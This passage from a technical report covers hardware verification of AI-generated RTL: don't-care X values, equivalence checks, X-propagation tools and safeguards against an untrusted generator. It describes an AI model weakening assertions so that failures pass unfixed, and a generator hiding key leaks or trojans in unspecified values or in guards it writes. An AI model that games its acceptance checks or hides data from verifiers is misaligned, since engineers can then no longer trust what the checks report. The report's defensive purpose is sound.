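The risk increases when a model can change the acceptance criteria after a failure. In Tan and colleagues' system, an AI analyzer uses the counterexample to attribute the fault to the RTL, the description or the assertion, and the system then revises that one. Allowing changes to the assertion is reasonable because AI-written assertions are often wrong, but weakening an assertion can remove the failure without correcting the RTL. Zheng and colleagues advise against letting an agent modify the artifact that defines its own acceptance criterion.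 They also describe AssertFix, a system that repairs failing assertions on the premise that the RTL is correct. If an AI model had written that RTL, the repair could change a correct assertion to match a faulty design.

Invariants are less of a concern as long as a checker proves them from the design, since it then doesn't matter whether a person or a model proposed them. Assumptions about a block's inputs remain a concern because a proof about that block alone can't show that neighboring blocks satisfy them.

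A model has the most freedom when it writes the reference. Zheng and colleagues also describe AutoVeriFix, which writes a reference program in Python from a written specification and then corrects its Verilog until the two agree. They caution that tests and designs derived from the same text may share the same misreading. In *SpecLoop* (2026), a model writes a specification for existing RTL and then rebuilds the RTL from it, and a formal tool compares the result with the original. The comparison can expose an omission in the specification that changes an output the original defines, but not one that affects only outputs the original leaves unspecified, because any rebuilt version would match there.

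*ChipBench* (2026) grades AI-written references by comparing them with a trusted design on more than 1,000 random inputs. If a reference is wrong for a single value of a 32-bit input, 1,000 random tests have about a one-in-four-million chance of finding the error. The trusted design runs in Verilator, which by default replaces an assigned X with a constant, so a reference could fail for disagreeing with a value the designer never specified.

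Tan and colleagues reduce the danger by using generated assertions to guide the model but not to make the final judgment. They judge whether a design is correct with the official tests and, for one group of benchmarks, also with an equivalence check against a fixed reference. On designs taken from an open-source processor, the share of first attempts that passed rose from 12 to 40 percent, so the assertions were useful even though the final judgment did not depend on them. A separate reference can catch a design that passed only because a model weakened a rule, provided that the reference specifies a value in the situation where the design went wrong.

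## Stricter X rules, proofs of unreachability and complete specification

An equivalence check can reject a design only where the reference specifies a value. Engineers can narrow this blind spot by specifying more behavior or by proving that the values they leave open never matter. Either approach takes engineering time, computing time or chip area, and no single remedy covers every kind of unspecified behavior.

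### Equality first, then a proof for every X

Turpin recommends this order for an equivalence check:

1. Run an equality check. If it passes, the comparison is finished.
2. If it fails, run a consistency check. A failure here is a mismatch that no choice of the reference's Xs can explain.
3. If the consistency check passes, find every X behind the differences from step 1 and prove that the design can never reach it. Accept the implementation only if all the proofs succeed.

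A netlist fails step 1 at every don't-care that the check compares, and many of these failures are false alarms. Suppose the one-hot controller, which uses only the codes 100, 010 and 001, also drives a two-bit status output:

```verilog
always @(*)
  case ({idle, busy, done})
    3'b100:  status = 2'b00;
    3'b010:  status = 2'b01;
    3'b001:  status = 2'b10;
    default: status = 2'bxx;
  endcase
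```

Synthesis can connect `done` and `busy` to the two bits of `status` without any gates. The equality check treats the three registers as free inputs, so it covers the code 000. The netlist outputs 00, the checker sets the reference's X bits to 11, and both bits mismatch. But the controller never enters 000 after a reset. The consistency check passes, and the one-hot invariant proves that the default line never runs, so the engineer can accept the netlist.

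In Turpin's two-output circuit, `o1` is unspecified whenever `i1` is 0, and nothing in the circuit prevents that input. Step 3 therefore fails for all four possible netlists, and the designer has to choose a value for `o1`. The same happens with Fern's key-leaking module if `control` can be 11. In the `casex` circuit, step 3 prevents an engineer from dismissing the mismatched register bits, because the design can reach the X that causes the mismatch.

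The procedure can't find openness that no X marks, or a trojan that is already in the reference.

### Which Xs are safe to keep

ARM automated most of the proofs for step 3 with Solidify, a property checker that extracts its checks from the RTL. Turpin says it takes no more skill to run than a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious constructs. The tool assigns each branch of a decision to one of three levels:

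- Reachable: some sequence of 0s and 1s leads to the branch.
- Dead code: the tool has proved that no such sequence exists.
- Redundant: the other branches already cover every combination of 0s and 1s, so only an X in simulation can lead there.

The danger depends on both this level and what the branch assigns.

| Branch | What it assigns | Turpin's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | X as a don't-care | Dangerous | Synthesis picks a value that can affect the chip |
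| Dead code | X as a don't-care | Beneficial | Synthesis can save logic without changing reachable behavior |
| Redundant | X that passes on an incoming unknown | Beneficial | The unknown stays visible in simulation |
| Redundant | 0 or 1 | Dangerous | The branch hides an unknown and has no other purpose |
| Reachable default | 0 or 1 | Dangerous | An incoming unknown becomes a definite value, as in an `if` |
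| Dead code | 0 or 1 | Dangerous | The logic has no use and may point to a bug |

Designers should remove reachable don't-cares but keep as many unreachable ones as they can. Proofs of unreachability assume that the chip starts from its reset state and that nobody uses a physical fault to force it into another state.

Some reachable Xs are harmless, but proving this takes more work. In one of Turpin's examples, a state machine in its first state assigns X to a counter's next value. The counter loads that value only when an enable signal is 1. The X is harmless if the enable signal is always 0 in the first state, so an engineer writes that rule and a property checker tries to prove it. The rule is enough only if nothing else reads the value. If another wire carried the value to an output, the two-copy test would be a better check because it covers every path to the listed observers.

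Turpin later used a sequential equivalence checker to compare a design with itself. According to a notice on EDACafe, the purpose was to uncover hidden Xs that ordinary equivalence checks miss. In the `casex` circuit, for example, one copy could load 11001100 into the register and the other 11000000, so their outputs in the next cycle would be 1 and 0. A sequential check can detect this difference because it follows the X through the register.

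### Simulators that follow both branches

Some simulators have an option that departs from the Verilog standard to reduce X-optimism. With the option on, when an `if` condition is X, the simulator evaluates both branches and merges the results. One mode keeps the bits that agree and sets the rest to X, as the conditional operator does. A more pessimistic mode sets the result to X even when the branches agree.

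On Turpin's circuit, the two modes change `o2` as follows.

| `i1` `i2` | Standard simulation | Milder merge | Pessimistic merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | X |
| 01 | 1 | X | X |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

`o2` is never 1 in either merged mode, so the simple test that each output can be both 0 and 1 now fails, and the engineer learns about the fault before synthesis.

Sutherland prefers something like the milder merge to proposals that always produce X, but warns that it can still cause false failures or lock up a simulation. An engineer may have to trace an X back through many lines and cycles to find its source. The merge also ignores relationships between unknowns. In the earlier example with `w1` and its inverse `w2`, a chip outputs either 01 or 10, but the merged result is XX, which also allows 00 and 11.

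Tech Design Forums' *X propagation*, an overview whose newest linked article dates from January 2019, lists several commercial products. Synopsys's VCS simulator offers the merge modes, and the CVC simulator changes the default rules so that an X may count as 0, 1 or X. The overview also lists formal tools from Jasper, Mentor Graphics and Real Intent that check where Xs can spread.

A team without such a simulator can run its tests twice, once with every X replaced by 1 and once with every X replaced by 0. Turpin calls this crude but sometimes effective. A more realistic option is to simulate the simplified logic, which the synthesis tool can write out as equations. On the two-output circuit, this should reproduce netlist B and expose the stuck output. The result applies only to the choices that version of the tool made.

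Some simulators can start each run with random values in uninitialized registers. These runs cover few of the possible starting states, since even 32 uninitialized bits have about 4.3 billion combinations.

Most Xs in a simulation are harmless, and engineers want tools to ignore them. Piper and Vimjam, whose company Real Intent sells X-analysis tools, describe a customer who wanted to see only the Xs likely to change how the design works. Their example is a shared address bus that stays at X until a component takes it over. The X matters only if something reads the bus before then. Ignoring such cases saves a lot of debugging, but Fern's bus trojans operate in these idle cycles. The trojans also put definite values on the bus, so even a stricter simulator would report no X.

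### Formal X-propagation

Formal X-propagation tools look for the same bugs without depending on test inputs. In *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*, Zhao, Yan and Feng describe how their team at Broadcom used one from Jasper. The tool generates assertions that no X can reach a clock, a reset, an `if` or `case` condition, or an output. For each assertion, it returns a proof, a counterexample or a bounded proof, which covers only a limited number of cycles.

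Before the chip went to manufacturing, the tool helped the team find a serious bug in the power-management controller of a four-core processor that extensive random simulation had missed. An analysis of the reset sequence showed that four registers were still unknown in the first cycle after reset, and the controller's next state depended on one of them. In simulation, the controller stayed in its power-on state because the simulator treated the unknown value as false. A real chip could have moved to a different state.

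The Broadcom team missed a bug in an audio block that engineers had extended from 16 channels to 17. The block kept its requests in a 17-bit signal numbered from 0 to 16, but a channel number could mistakenly reach 17. In simulation, reading the missing bit returned X, and an `if` then sent the state machine back to idle. On the chip, the state machine could stay in its current state, and the system hung whenever someone used the new channel. The team noticed this only months into testing the finished chip, then tried several methods to see which would have found the bug earlier.

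| Method | Part of the design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with merged branches | Code that synthesis can process | The existing tests for the new channel failed |
| Formal X-propagation | The module with the bug | Counterexamples |
| Formal X-propagation, two-hour limit | The whole audio block | No violations, only bounded proofs |
| Automatic check for out-of-range indexes | The whole audio block | Counterexamples, found quickly |

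Zhao and colleagues admit that they chose the right module only because they already knew where the bug was. Otherwise they would probably have run the tool on the whole block and missed the bug. They now look for sources of X first, using a linter, a reset analysis and the index check. Then they run the X-propagation tool on the smallest module that contains both the source and the logic that reads the X. If the tool gives only a bounded proof, they also run simulation with merged branches.

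After finding the bug, the team decided to disable the new channel in software instead of making a new chip. They added this restriction to the formal tool as a constraint, and it then proved all the assertions, including those that had failed.

The tool's targets include outputs, so it should also flag the unspecified output in Fern's first toy module. However, Fern warns that some X-analysis tools examine only a limited number of cycles, such as the reset sequence, and would miss a don't-care that the design reaches later.

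### Replacing Xs with fixed values

ARM removed more than 5,500 Xs from its ARM1136 processor core, partly as a precaution. It had investigated the danger of Xs hiding bugs before any of its netlists had shown the problem. The dead-code check on the core had taken a weekend because the tool could set each X to either value. After the removal, the check took less than two hours.

ARM used a logic minimizer, a program that picks the don't-care values that give the simplest logic. Turpin describes two ways to do this. Espresso simplifies a table of inputs and outputs, and the designer can keep the original table in the code as a comment. Synopsys's compiler can instead rewrite the RTL as simplified logic equations. Either way, the chosen values become part of the RTL, so simulation shows their effects and later equivalence checks require the implementation to match them.

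The disadvantage is that synthesis loses some freedom to optimize, though in the elliptic-curve processor, fixing only the definitely dangerous bits added almost no area. Letting a minimizer choose the values would probably add less area than setting them to zero, because it picks values that simplify the logic. Zhao and colleagues doubt that don't-cares save enough to matter in a chip with a billion transistors, and would allow them only on a path that limits the chip's speed, and only if measurements show an improvement. But they report no area measurements of their own. The elliptic-curve figures support the narrower rule of fixing the dangerous Xs and keeping those that a tool has proved safe.

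When designers remove an X, someone has to choose the value that replaces it. An untrusted generator could replace the `4'bxxxx` in Fern's module with `key`, and the new code would pass a consistency check against the old code. If the team then adopted the new code as the reference, designs that didn't leak the key would fail later checks. An equality check between the old and new RTL would list each place where the generator had chosen a value, for a trusted engineer to review. The review would be harder if the generator had also rewritten the code as logic equations.

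Replacing Xs in the code doesn't affect registers without a reset. Turpin recommends resetting every register except large ones that hold data. Zhao and colleagues would reset all registers, including the clock divider that works from either starting value. They point out that the divider's starting value can still matter if other registers respond to the falling edge of the divided clock.

### Languages without open values

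A hardware language can also prevent designers from writing X. *Arch* (Zhao, 2026) presents such a language, intended for AI-generated designs. It has no symbol for X, and its compiler rejects code that leaves a signal without a value on some path, such as an `if` with a missing `else`. Every register must be declared either with a reset value or explicitly without one. Zhao's name also appears on the Broadcom paper.

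Some unknowns remain, and Arch handles most of them with checks during simulation. It stops the simulation when an index is out of range or a number is divided by zero. The index check would have caught the audio bug if a test had used the faulty channel number. With an optional setting, the simulator also warns when the design reads a register it has never written. The compiler adds assertions for indexes and division to the SystemVerilog it produces, so formal tools can check them too.

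Arch also lets a designer state when a register's contents are meaningful:

```
reg data:  UInt<64> guard valid;
reg valid: Bool reset rst => false;
```

The word `guard` means that `data` has no reset and matters only when `valid` is 1. The simulator can then warn if `valid` becomes 1 before the design writes to `data`. Zhao also used a formal tool to prove that a correct design follows this rule and to find a counterexample when the write was missing.

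The guard turns off the warning about reading unwritten data, on the assumption that any logic reading `data` will check `valid` first, but it doesn't prevent other logic from reading `data` while `valid` is 0. Arch is stricter about its built-in bus connections, where the compiler warns about any read outside an `if` that tests the valid signal.

Zhao suggests passing guards to equivalence checkers, which often report false mismatches in registers whose contents don't currently matter. The checker would then ignore all 64 bits of `data` whenever `valid` is 0. This would remove the false alarms but let the generator hide information in those bits. The same guard could instead give the two-copy test a signal and its condition, which engineers otherwise list by hand. But if the generator writes the guards, it also controls what the check ignores.

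Designs written in Arch passed 441 of 443 tests from the VerilogEval and CVDP benchmarks, so ordinary designs don't seem to need an X. But leaving out X doesn't make the generator's choices trustworthy, since the compiler would also accept `key` at the unused setting in Fern's module. The language helps most when a trusted person uses it to write the reference, because the equality and consistency checks then both require the values that person chose.

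Arch's simulator uses only the values 0 and 1, so it can hide bugs that an X would reveal. Its runtime checks cover only the inputs that someone tries. For outside components and designs that switch off parts of the chip, Zhao recommends also running formal X-propagation on the generated SystemVerilog.

### Forcing idle outputs to a fixed value

Arch requires a value on every path, but the value can still be arbitrary when no transfer is taking place. To close this gap, the specification must also define idle outputs. The simplest rule is that a signal must be 0 whenever it is not valid, so that an observer learns from it only that the bus is idle. In AXI4, every other signal in a channel would have to be 0 whenever the channel's valid signal is 0.

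The rule is easy to write, but implementing it takes a lot of extra logic. AXI4 has separate channels for read addresses, write addresses, read data and write data. With 32-bit addresses and 64-bit data, these channels have 192 address and data wires per connection. Each wire needs logic that passes the original value during a transfer and 0 otherwise. Fern considers the added area and power too high for many designs and suggests two rules that add less.

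One option is to force only the control signals to 0 between transfers. In the first bus trojan, the signals that select which bytes to write were normally 0001, and the trojan set them to 1001 to mark stolen data. Forcing them to 0 would remove the marker that the receiving component relied on, but the data wires could still carry stolen data, and an attacker might put a marker in the data itself.

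The other approach is to require a signal to keep its last valid value until the next transfer. A monitor in the test program can record the value and report any change, which takes much less hardware than forcing the signal to 0. But a monitor covers only the situations the tests create, and engineers have to write a suitable rule for each signal.

Even a standard bus can need many such rules. In APB, a simpler bus protocol from ARM, the error signal is valid only in the last cycle of a transfer, and the ready signal can take any value in the setup phase. Fern shows that a trojan could use a combination of the two during setup to mark hidden data. A rule that covers only the idle bus would miss this, because a transfer has already begun. The two-copy test avoids such rules but needs its own list of signals and conditions.

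### Combining the remedies

The table lists the main gaps and a remedy for each.

| Gap | Remedy | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable X in the reference | Turpin's procedure, then a fixed value for each dangerous X | Proof effort and some extra logic | A bad choice of fixed value |
| X hidden by simulation rules | Merged branches and formal X-propagation | False alarms and longer runs | Inputs that nobody tries, and bounded proofs that stop too early |
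| X stored in a register | Sequential comparison of the design with itself | More computation than a combinational check | Effects that appear after the cycles covered |
| Registers with no starting value | Resets, reset analysis and warnings about unwritten data | Wiring and chip area | Large data registers left without a reset |
| Unproved assumptions | Proofs about the design and its neighboring blocks | Computation and engineering time | Physical faults that break the assumptions |
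| Transitions out of unused states | Search of the netlist | Up to several hours, even for a small state machine | Triggers that use ordinary states |
| Idle outputs | Fixed or held values | Logic on many wires, or a rule for each signal | Signals and phases that no rule covers |
| Unspecified values without an X | Two-copy test | Someone has to list the signals and conditions | Anything missing from the list |
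| Internal don't-cares | Synthesis that removes redundant logic | Longer synthesis | Additions that survive it |
| Rules written by the generator | Rules and a reference that the generator cannot change | Independent engineering work | Mistakes in the specification |

None of the studies behind this table tested all these remedies together on a design from an untrusted generator. The following order is an inference from their separate results:

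1. Fix the reference, the assumptions, the comparison harness and the list of observers before the generator starts, and don't let it change them.
2. Look for reachable Xs, uninitialized registers and out-of-range indexes in the reference. Give dangerous Xs fixed values, and keep an X only if a tool has proved it safe.
3. Compare the generated RTL with the reference using Turpin's procedure, with a sequential checker if the registers don't match. Prove every assumption, and treat an inconclusive result as a failure.
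4. Run the two-copy test on the generated RTL, including signals that have no X but are meaningless in some cycles.
5. Synthesize the accepted RTL with a tool that the generator doesn't control, using settings that remove redundant logic. Compare the netlist with the original reference as well as with the generated RTL.
6. Search the netlist for transitions out of unused states, as *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* does, if an attacker might be able to cause physical faults.

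The first two steps come first because a leak in the reference would pass every later comparison. They also need doing only once per reference, while the other steps must be repeated for each new design. The netlist search is last because it can take hours and isn't needed for a design that fails an earlier step.
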